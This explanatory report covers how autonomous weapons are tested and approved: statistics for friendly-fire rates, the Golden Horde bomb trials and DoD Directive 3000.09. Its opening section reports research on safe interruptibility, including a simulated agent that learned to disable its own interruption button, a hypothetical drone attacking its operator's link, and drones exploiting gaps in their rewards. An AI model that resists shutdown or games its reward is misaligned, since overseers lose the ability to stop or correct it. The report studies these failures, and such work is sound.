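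### Learning to ignore interruptions

Another approach changes the learning method so that interruptions do not affect what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider that work more important.

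Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour. If π is the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the policy it actually follows is:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × π

Here I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because the operator has pressed a button, and θ is the chance that the system then obeys. Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1 at first, because an agent that people always stop at the same place can never learn what lies beyond it. θ must then rise towards 1 as the agent learns. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions.

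A small example in the paper shows why an ordinary reward maximiser fails this test. In one state, the agent can repeat a safe action for a reward of 0.9 each time, or move to a second state where it can get 1 each time. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If an operator interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

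Whether a learning method has this flaw can depend on a single term in its calculations. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If an operator forces the next action, the learning algorithm Sarsa includes the resulting loss in its estimate of future reward, so it assigns a lower value to states where it is interrupted. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, whatever the operator did. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to base its estimate on an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced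 one.

A safely interruptible drone in the ten-site example would calculate the mission's value as if the operator would never veto a strike. Its expected score would be 10 points with or without the radio link, so it would have no reason to attack the link. But it would still assign value to the forbidden sites, so the operator's override would have to work every time.

The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other and that it keeps trying every action indefinitely. A simulator can meet the first condition by restarting after each crash, but a real drone can't undo the destruction of a friendly battery. The proof also covers only long-run behaviour, so it does not guarantee good behaviour after any particular amount of training. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) adds that the method blocks learning about the lost reward only if designers relax one of its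 parameters slowly enough.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct for the task. Their method removes the bias that interruptions introduce, but it does not correct a reward that ignores friendly forces. They leave open whether every learning method can easily be made safe, and are unsure about policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Groups of drones add a difficulty, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning at once.

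Leike and colleagues tested the prediction in another small simulated world. An agent had to pass through a square where, half the time, an interruption held it until the end of the run. It could take a longer route to press a button that disabled the interruptions. A program called A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But this required a small change to Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one it had proposed.

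This is evidence for the mechanism in Hamilton's story, because a trained program did disable its own off switch for a higher score. It is weak evidence about weapons, because the program's world was a grid of at most 100 squares, the researchers had put the button that disabled the switch there, and the programs date from 2017.

### What researchers reward in simulated SEAD

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents in simulation to suppress enemy air defences. The missions were highly simplified, and strike aircraft learned to take advantage of jammers and decoys. The researchers warn that reward functions can "drastically change AI behavior in often unexpected ways" and must capture risk and intent accurately.

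*Autonomous Task Planning of Intelligent Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm* (2025) describes the full reward function used to train three simulated drones to find and hit eight moving ground targets within a time limit. The drones shared a reward for hitting all eight. Each drone also earned points for getting close to a target and keeping it in view, and lost points for flying too low or too near another drone. After 10,000 rounds of training, the drones succeeded more than 95% of the time.

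This reward has no term for an operator, a veto, friendly ground forces or civilians. The drones could not have learned to attack their operator, because the simulation did not include one. They also had no chance to learn restraint, because every ground vehicle in the simulation was an enemy. In the earlier formulas, this means the number of false targets, N, was zero. The 95% success rate therefore does not measure how often the drones would attack the wrong vehicle.

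A similar gap appears in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026), which trains a drone to cross defended airspace. The reward depends on progress towards the destination, exposure to enemy units, leaving the permitted area and failing the mission. Such omissions are reasonable in research on navigation or teamwork, but they would be serious in a weapon.

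These studies also use more complex learning methods than those in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs. The drone swarm's method can learn from stored experience, as Q-learning can, but this similarity does not guarantee that the proofs apply to it. Zhang and colleagues favour proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly, as A2C does.

Researchers sometimes want an agent to behave in surprising ways. Garcia (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Maneuvering and Firing Decisions in SEAD Operations*, trained an agent on three simulated missions and designed experiments to make emergent behaviour more likely. An unexpected tactic can be valuable if it defeats a missile battery. But the same training can also produce tactics that exploit a mistake in the scoring, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from a high score alone.

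The clearest recent example of such a mistake in SEAD research is a mundane one from *Autonomous Task Planning of Intelligent Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm*. According to the paper, without a penalty for flying low, a drone would descend to the minimum height to see as much of the ground as possible. The designers had rewarded finding targets and had to add the penalty to keep the drones at a suitable altitude. The paper does not compare training with and without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unclear.

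The example supports the general point that an agent will exploit whatever its reward leaves out, but it involves no deception or resistance to control. A similar fault can arise without learning, as with the "go for broke" tactic that Kish and colleagues calculated.

Flying too low is also easy to notice, because any simulation shows altitude, but a simulation with no friendly radars would not reveal a habit of attacking them.

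## What can simulation show, and what can it not?

Simulation lets testers fly a weapon through more missions than any test range could host, including ones too dangerous or rare to stage. It is the only practical way to look for errors that happen once in thousands of flights. But it can reveal only errors its designers made possible. The drone-swarm researchers in the previous section simulated no friendly vehicles, so more runs would not have shown how their drones treated them.

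For this reason, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises using simulation alongside live testing rather than in place of it.

### From software alone to live flights

Testers usually begin with everything simulated and bring in real parts as the weapon matures. The cheapest method is software-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers run the weapon's own code on ordinary computers. Another program simulates the flight, the terrain and the emitters, and gives the code the measurements the weapon's sensors would have produced. Engineers can run thousands of missions this way, but they learn nothing about faults in the weapon's receiver or wiring.

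Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real electronics to a simulation. The seeker or flight computer sits on a bench while other equipment feeds it artificial signals, such as simulated radar pulses. This can reveal a processor that is too slow or two components that fail to exchange messages. The signals lack the reflections and interference of a real landscape unless engineers add them.

The Department of Defense calls a simulation "virtual" if real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" if the people are simulated too. If a weapon has an operator, designers can use a virtual simulation to measure how often the operator stops a bad attack, but in a constructive one they have to assume that rate.

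Live flights often start on a substitute aircraft. The guidebook describes a progression from small drones, such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, and then to the aircraft that will carry the software in service. A substitute exposes the software to real weather and sensor noise at less risk. However, it may fly differently from the final aircraft or carry different sensors, so good results on the substitute do not guarantee the same on the final aircraft. Testers can also combine live flight with simulation, for example by flying a real aircraft over an empty range while a computer simulates missile batteries.

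### The Golden Horde bombs

A flight test in December 2020 shows what the later stages can catch. In a programme called Golden Horde, the US Air Force Research Laboratory had modified Small Diameter Bombs to communicate and divide up targets in flight. Before take-off, planners loaded rules of engagement and a list of approved group behaviours.

On 15 December an F-16 released two of these bombs. They began communicating with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The software applied its preloaded rules, ranked the jammer below other targets and picked the two with the highest priority. The commands from the collaboration software never reached the navigation system because of what AFRL calls "an improper weapon software load", so the bombs flew to a fail-safe location and hit neither target.

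A simulation of the decision software alone would probably have counted this flight as a success, because the software chose the intended targets. The fault lay in the connection between that software and another part of the bomb. A hardware-in-the-loop test might have exposed it, but only if engineers had used the same software load as the bombs. The fail-safe location limited the consequences, which supports using fallbacks that do not depend on the decision software.

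AFRL (2021) reports that engineers then corrected the fault and checked the new software in hardware-in-the-loop simulations. On 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last demonstration, two bombs attacked a single target together while two others attacked separate ones. AFRL reports that the timing algorithm needed no software changes to do this.

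The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) dropped plans for further flights with airborne decoys and turned to a simulation environment called the Colosseum. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* lists the environment's basic tools as software-in-the-loop simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and substitute drones for quick flight tests of new algorithms.

Three flights with at most four bombs each can show that the system can work, but they are far too few to measure how often it would choose a wrong target. AFRL's announcements give no such rate. AFRL calls the bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preloaded rules and approved behaviours, but that alone would not make them semi-autonomous under the US definition.

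### A simulated campaign, step by step

Suppose testers want to know how often a radar-hunting munition attacks a friendly radar. They begin by choosing the conditions to vary, such as the terrain, the number of civilian emitters, how long radars transmit and how old the map of friendly positions is. Six conditions with three settings each give 729 combinations, so testers often run only some of them.

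Cheney and King (2020) used a common shortcut to reduce the number of test combinations in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a thesis that Jacques supervised at AFIT. With three conditions at three settings each, the 27 possible combinations form a cube. Testers run only the eight corners, the centres of the six faces and the centre of the cube, which makes 15 combinations. They then fit a smooth surface to the results and use it to predict what happens at other settings.

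A smooth surface works well for gradual effects, such as a mission taking longer as the number of false targets grows, but it can miss a sudden failure between the tested points. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) also describes "space-filling" designs, which spread the test points across the whole range of conditions. These designs are a better choice if nobody knows where the failures are.

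Cheney and King simulated one search drone, and then two drones with three levels of cooperation. In a run with three drones, they found a fault. The rules for sharing work gave too much weight to distance, so a drone would break off its search to confirm a target it had just found itself, which defeats much of the purpose of confirmation. Simulation is well suited to finding faults like this because they follow from the decision rules and do not depend on how realistic the simulated sensors are.

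Next, the program draws the details of each mission at random, including the positions of the enemy, friendly and civilian radars. Analysts call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Jacques warns that too many of these simulations use the same number of targets and false targets in every run. For instance, if an area holds one enemy radar on average and the number follows a Poisson distribution, about 37% of missions should have none.

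The error can be larger with friendly radars. In the earlier example, friendly radars match the target description, and the weapon accepts each one with a probability of 0.723. If every simulated mission contains exactly two of these radars, a weapon that could keep flying would reject both in 8% of full searches. If the number varies around an average of two, the weapon would accept none in 24% of full searches, partly because some areas contain no friendly radars.

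A simulation program moves the weapon through an area and decides what happens at each object it meets. *Smart Munitions Effectiveness Model* (Welling and Aguirre, 2024) describes a US Army program that does this for artillery munitions. It simulates detection, recognition, target ranking, any cooperation between munitions, the hit and the kill, in that order, and uses a probability to settle each uncertain step. It can include false targets, but in the published example the munitions recognise everything they detect, so the results cover destructive power and accuracy, not mistaken identity.

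### Finding the conditions that cause errors

After the runs, testers count the wrong attacks and look for what they have in common. For example, an invented campaign consists of 10,000 simulated missions with the weapon from the earlier worked example. In 1,000 of them, one friendly radar of the same model as the target is in the search area. An avoidance zone normally protects it, but in 100 of those missions its battery has moved out of the zone since planners drew the map.

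| Friendly radar of the matching model | Missions | Expected attacks on it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the area | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Inside its avoidance zone | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside its avoidance zone | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| All missions | 10,000 | 36 | 0.36% |

The 36% comes from extending the earlier formulas to one friendly radar that the weapon accepts as readily as the enemy's. The average is only 0.36%, but every wrong attack happens in a situation that a commander could recognise in advance. The remedy is to update the map before launch, or not to launch if a friendly battery may have moved.

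In a small campaign of 100 missions, testers would have about a 70% chance of seeing no attack on a friendly radar. They are more likely to see one if they deliberately simulate many missions with a moved battery. They can then weight the rate of attacks in those missions by how often batteries really move.

That weight is an input that the simulation cannot supply. If batteries were outside their zones in 5% of missions instead of 1%, the overall rate would rise to 1.8%, even though the weapon had not changed. The 36% does not depend on this guess, so a rate for each condition is more useful to a commander than one average.

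Some clusters of errors also arise by chance. A tester who compares 20 harmless conditions at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look dangerous. In simulation, the tester can easily check by running several thousand new missions under the suspicious condition and seeing whether the errors recur.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a weapon makes no wrong attacks in n independent trials. Its true error rate need not be zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

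(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

Testers would need about 60,000 trials without a targeting error to show that a weapon's error rate is below 1 in 20,000, roughly the rate per sortie at which Patriot batteries shot down coalition aircraft in 2003. At ten flights a day, the trials would take more than 16 years, and testing a weapon that destroys itself in each attack would use up 60,000 munitions. Testers can save munitions by carrying the seeker on an aircraft and recording what it would have attacked, but the flying would still take far too long.

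The test also becomes harder to pass with each error:

| Wrong attacks in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 155,000 |

These limits apply if the testers fix the number of trials beforehand. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, the real confidence is lower than 95%.

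A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 40,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of getting through 60,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, a weapon would need a true error rate of about 1 in 570,000. Testers who expect a weapon to be only slightly better than the requirement should plan for far more than 60,000 runs.

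The assumption that runs are independent is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Suppose testers fly 3,000 missions over each of 20 simulated landscapes, for a total of 60,000 runs. If errors arise from some feature of the landscape, such as a hillside that reflects radar pulses, the testers have tried only 20 landscapes. Even if they picked the landscapes at random and no run produced an error, up to about 14% of similar landscapes could still cause errors. More runs over the same 20 would not lower that figure.

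### The error rate of the simulated world

The 3/n rule applies to the system that the testers sampled, which here is a computer program. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which sets rules for simulations in operational testing, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks as testers add samples. Systematic uncertainty comes from constant errors in a measurement or a model, and stays the same however many samples they collect.

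A precise result can therefore be badly wrong. With 60,000 simulated flights of the weapon in the earlier example, the margin of statistical error on its share of false attacks would be only about 0.4 percentage points either way. But if the real error rate per object were twice the simulated one, the true share would be almost 20 percentage points higher, and no one could detect this from the simulated results.

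How much a simulation can show about recognition errors depends on how it represents recognition. In the simpler kind, the program takes the weapon's error rates from a confusion matrix and draws a random number at each encounter. Jacques models search munitions this way and says the results can be no better than the inputs. Such a simulation can show how a given error rate affects a mission, but not whether the rate is correct.

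A more detailed simulation generates the radar pulses themselves and passes them to the weapon's real recognition software. It can uncover errors that nobody programmed into the simulation, such as the software merging pulses from two radars into one false signature. The Department of Defense recommends using the actual software where practical. But the results depend on how closely the artificial pulses resemble real ones.

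More detailed simulations also take more computing time. If the weapon's software runs only in real time, 60,000 one-hour missions take almost seven years on one computer, or 25 days on a hundred. The Department of Defense warns that decision software built to run in real time may behave unrealistically when a simulation runs faster.

Engineers call the remaining difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap", and it can have ordinary causes. According to the same guidebook, Unity and Unreal Engine, two video-game engines that developers also use for simulation, handle rotation differently, which makes it harder to connect them to each other and to live equipment. An error in converting a direction could make a weapon appear to face the wrong way when it doesn't, or hide the fact that it does.

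### Accuracy that did not carry over

The best-known military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One news report, describes his account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

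The 90% was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, though people often retell the result as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The report says that the program performed well in the original conditions but gives no figure, so the size of the fall is unknown. Simpson was more worried by the mismatch between the program's confidence and its accuracy, and called the program "confidently wrong". A stricter confidence threshold would have given little protection if the program's confidence was just as high when it was wrong.

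The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the account does not establish which change made the program perform worse. It also omits the number of test images. Even so, it clearly shows the risk of repeating tests under one set of conditions. Testing on sixty thousand more images from the first sensor would have increased statistical confidence in a misleading result.

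Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have many pictures of a target from overhead but very few from other angles, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly make up the shortage with synthetic images. These can widen the range of views a program learns from, but they bring the reality gap into training as well as testing. If developers then test the program on images from the same generator, the test cannot detect a flaw in the generator, because the training and test images share it.

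Simulated data can also be easier to classify than real data. Zuo and colleagues' radar-recognition network did better on simulated signals than on any of its three sets of real recordings, even though it had trained on labelled real signals before the real tests. The gap would probably be larger for a weapon trained only on simulated signals.

Conditions can matter as much as the source of the data. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's AI targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are more than two years old and may not describe the current system. Even so, testers need a separate result for each condition, because a commander who relied on the 60% figure in fog would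 greatly overestimate the system's accuracy.

A commander also needs to know more than how accurately a system recognises objects. In a report on testing military AI, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component or system may not reflect how well it performs in operations, and recommends revising the measures as testing proceeds (CNAS, 2025). For instance, a recognition score does not include the number of false targets in the area.

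### Checking the simulation against live tests

US testers try to close the gap between simulation and reality through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that programmers have built the simulation as specified. Validation compares it with the real world. Accreditation, under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), is an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

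The purpose matters because a simulation can be good at one task and poor at another. A program that accurately predicts where a missile lands may represent civilian radars crudely or leave them out. A program accredited for estimating hits would need a new accreditation before testers used it to estimate friendly fire.

Validation works best as a cycle. Modellers predict the result of a live test, testers carry it out, and the modellers correct the simulation where the prediction was wrong. Checking the corrected version takes new live data, because *DoD Manual 5000.102* forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. Otherwise modellers could adjust the simulation until it reproduced past flights without learning whether it could predict a new one.

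Live tests are usually too few to check the rate of a rare error directly. Suppose a simulation predicts a wrong attack on 1% of flights, and ten live flights produce none. The two results agree, but ten clean flights would also be consistent with a true rate as high as 26%. The usual statistical tests for a difference between simulated and live results have the same weakness, because with very little live data they often fail to detect a difference that exists.

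Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing measurements, instead of outcomes, with the simulation. A single flight may yield thousands of pulse measurements and bearings, along with the distance at which the seeker first detected each radar. If these match the simulation across many conditions, testers have some reason to trust its predictions about rarer events. The spread of the measurements has to match as well as the average, because wrong attacks often come from unusually bad measurements.

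When a full test is impossible, the manual allows testers to validate a simulation in parts, for instance by checking the seeker model in a laboratory and the flight model on a range. They must also check the connections between the parts, and the first Golden Horde flight illustrates why.

Welling and Aguirre compared the results of their Army program with those of a simulation from the early 1990s, and they report a high level of confidence in the new program. The older one had been through its own accreditation, so the comparison is useful for finding programming mistakes. But two simulations can agree because they share an assumption, and Welling and Aguirre describe the physical testing behind the Army's existing models as limited.

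The enemy is the hardest part of a simulation to validate, because testers can rarely fly against the actual radars that a weapon will face, and intelligence on how those radars transmit in wartime may be incomplete. The Department of Defense classes this as knowledge uncertainty, which only new kinds of information can reduce. Testers can vary the uncertain values and report how much the result changes. Jacques recommends this for the false-attack rate, because earlier studies had found that it was the most critical factor in the success of search munitions. If a plausible change in one unknown value turns an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one, further runs will not show whether the risk is acceptable. *DoD Manual 5000.102* accepts that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

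For recognition software, a companion rulebook applies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a set of test data that developers never see, with examples both like and unlike the training data. This directly addresses the failure that Simpson described, provided that the testers think of the right differences. However, the hidden set may contain synthetic data, so hiding it from developers does not ensure that it is realistic.

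The manual mainly covers software that learns from labelled examples. When the department issued it in December 2024, it excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them matured. The manual would therefore not cover a weapon that had learned its tactics from rewards, even though training such a weapon would depend on simulation more than training any other kind.

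## Who approves such a weapon, and on what evidence?

In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must approve most offensive autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces put them into service. The rules come from the Department of Defense's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. They specify the kinds of evidence officials need, but set no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target.

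The directive determines which weapons need an extra review on top of the usual ones. It doesn't ban any weapons, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it does.

Suppose the US Air Force wants a loitering munition that attacks any radar of three specified types within a set area for two hours. It is fire-and-forget, so nobody can contact it after launch.

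### Does the munition need senior approval?

The directive applies here because it covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply, because users of this munition, like users of the Harpy, select only types of radar and not a specific target group. Adding a mode in which an operator approves each strike would not avoid the review, because the directive also covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

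Three other groups of weapons are exempt:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

All three exemptions apply only to weapons aimed at equipment rather than people. The munition meets that condition, but it carries an explosive warhead and searches for its targets. Adding a data link and an abort button would not exempt it, because the first two exemptions cover only defence. If its makers replaced the warhead with a jammer, it could qualify for the last exemption, even though the same software would still choose the same radars.

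A Patriot-type battery in automatic mode appears to fit the first exemption, because its crew can stop an engagement and it defends bases against attacks that leave little time to react. The directive does not name Patriot, so this is an inference. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the exemption ruled out "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version instead limits the exemption to "materiel targets" (equipment), and it is not obvious that an aircraft with a crew qualifies.

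If the inference is right, a new system like the one that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could enter service without the senior review. The short time available to respond does not fully justify this, since officials could review the system years before it is used in combat. A better justification may be that armed forces have long experience with such defences. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review.

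The service that wants the weapon initially decides whether it is exempt. The service has to document that decision before formal development and again before putting the weapon into operational use. A working group of officials can advise, but only if the service asks. The directive does not expressly require anyone outside the service to check the decision.

### What the reviewers must verify

Three people must approve the munition before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US officer. It needs approval again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

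The first review comes early. In most programmes, formal development begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design, so reviewers see plans, and perhaps simulations and prototypes, but no finished weapon.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, procedures and training allow it |
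| Time and place | The weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use take them into account | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
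| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
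| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The limits on time and place are fairly easy to test. For example, engineers can interfere with the munition's satellite navigation and observe what it does when it can no longer determine whether it is inside its permitted area. Because it has no link to an operator, it cannot receive new instructions and would have to break off.

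The item on non-targets is the most relevant to friendly fire. Reviewers could ask whether any ally operates one of the three radar types, how old the map of friendly positions may be at launch, and what the munition does with an unknown signal. The 2023 directive improves on the 2012 version, which had no such item. But the item appears only in the first review, before there is a finished weapon to test. Tests before fielding must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, though the directive doesn't require a separate rate of attacks on friendly or civilian radars.

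The human-judgment item may allow a weapon that nobody can contact. People dispute what "appropriate levels" means, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it refers to broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not to manual control. A commander might satisfy the item by choosing the radar types, the area and the two hours.

The AI principles could be harder to meet. One of them calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody could switch off the munition in flight, so its makers would have to argue that an automatic cut-off is enough. The principles apply only if the munition counts as using AI. A munition that recognised radars with a neural network clearly would, but one that used fixed rules to compare signals with a list might not, even if it made the same mistakes.

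### How many mistakes are acceptable?

The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but does not say who decides what is acceptable or how to measure it. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", though no such thresholds for wrong attacks appear to be public.

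The wording about testing also changed in 2023. Testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected in realistic conditions in the 2012 version, but provide "sufficient confidence" that they do in the current one. Senior reviewers, who used to have to ensure that a weapon met the conditions, now have to verify that it does. However, the section on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

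The newer wording is more accurate because testing cannot rule out every wrong attack. But confidence is a statistical idea, and the directive gives no figures to make it precise. A usable requirement would state a maximum error rate, a confidence level and the conditions in which both apply.

Because of these omissions, a service could report the munition's attacks on friendly radars in the hypothetical test campaign described earlier either as 0.36% of all missions or as 36% of those in which a friendly battery had moved. The directive does not require it to present the higher figure, although a careful reviewer would ask for it.

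One reason not to set the same error limit for every weapon is that a small munition wrongly attacking an empty radar trailer is much less serious than a large missile wrongly attacking a crowded airport. The directive accordingly ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences. Reviewers could still set a limit for each weapon, for example by approving a munition on condition that its rate of attacks on friendly radars stayed below a stated figure. Any such conditions would probably be classified.

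The department played down the 2023 revision, stating in its official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), that the core of the directive remained unchanged. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the revision the first major policy update since 2012.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be unable to choose new targets on their own if the link to the operator failed. The 2023 version dropped this rule. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would now have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review unless another exemption applied.

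### Changes after approval

Approval covers only the weapon and the uses that officials have reviewed. A modified version needs two new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Adding a fourth radar type to the munition's list might be a substantial change. So might using it near busy civilian ports after approval for use over a desert, because there would be many more false targets. The directive does not define "substantially", so a series of small changes could add up to a large one without new approval.

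Smaller changes can require new tests without a new approval. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, testers have to check that software changes have not weakened its safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, such as a mode for searching with the camera after a radar shuts down, the weapon needs further tests in that state. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, directs this work and can require the whole system to repeat operational testing. The military service must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

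The hardest case for a radar-hunting munition is probably an update to its emitter library. The reviewers want proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, which would let them correct a faulty entry during a war. But a corrected entry may also match a radar that the old one rejected, and a wartime update leaves little time for flight tests. The directive requires testers to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. Engineers could run a new library against stored recordings of friendly and civilian radars overnight. This would reveal conflicts only with the radars they had recorded.

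### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the senior officials who conduct it. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate part of the directive still requires a legal review of every such weapon. The waiver clause mentions neither that part nor the section on testing, so on paper the tests and the legal review are still required when the senior review is waived.

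It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not had to put any weapon through it. The outlet concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version, the Pentagon did not discuss any particular weapon. There is therefore no public example of the evidence reviewers have accepted.

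### An order to rewrite the directive

The directive may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, no version newer than the 2023 text appears to be public.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed". Applied strictly to each flight, that definition would exclude the imagined munition, because nobody can correct it after launch. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for engineers to correct it between flights. The memorandum also required standard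 methods by early October for testing national-security AI, but does not set an error limit itself.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, and that enemies therefore had a reason to cause one. The warning is plausible for a radar-hunting weapon, since a deceptive signal might draw it towards an ally's radar. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules.

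Other critics focus on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants them updated rather than completely rewritten. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system. This could matter in SEAD, where a separate program might choose the radars and send their positions to a simple missile. If an operator approved the program's list without checking it, the missile could still count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review.

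AI suppliers are unlikely to provide an extra check. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon later took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that the armed forces rely on.

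### What Congress requires and may require

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but has not limited which ones it may approve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, send them a report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These duties make it harder to approve a weapon without Congress knowing, but they neither require the department to tell the public nor set a standard for the evidence needed for approval.

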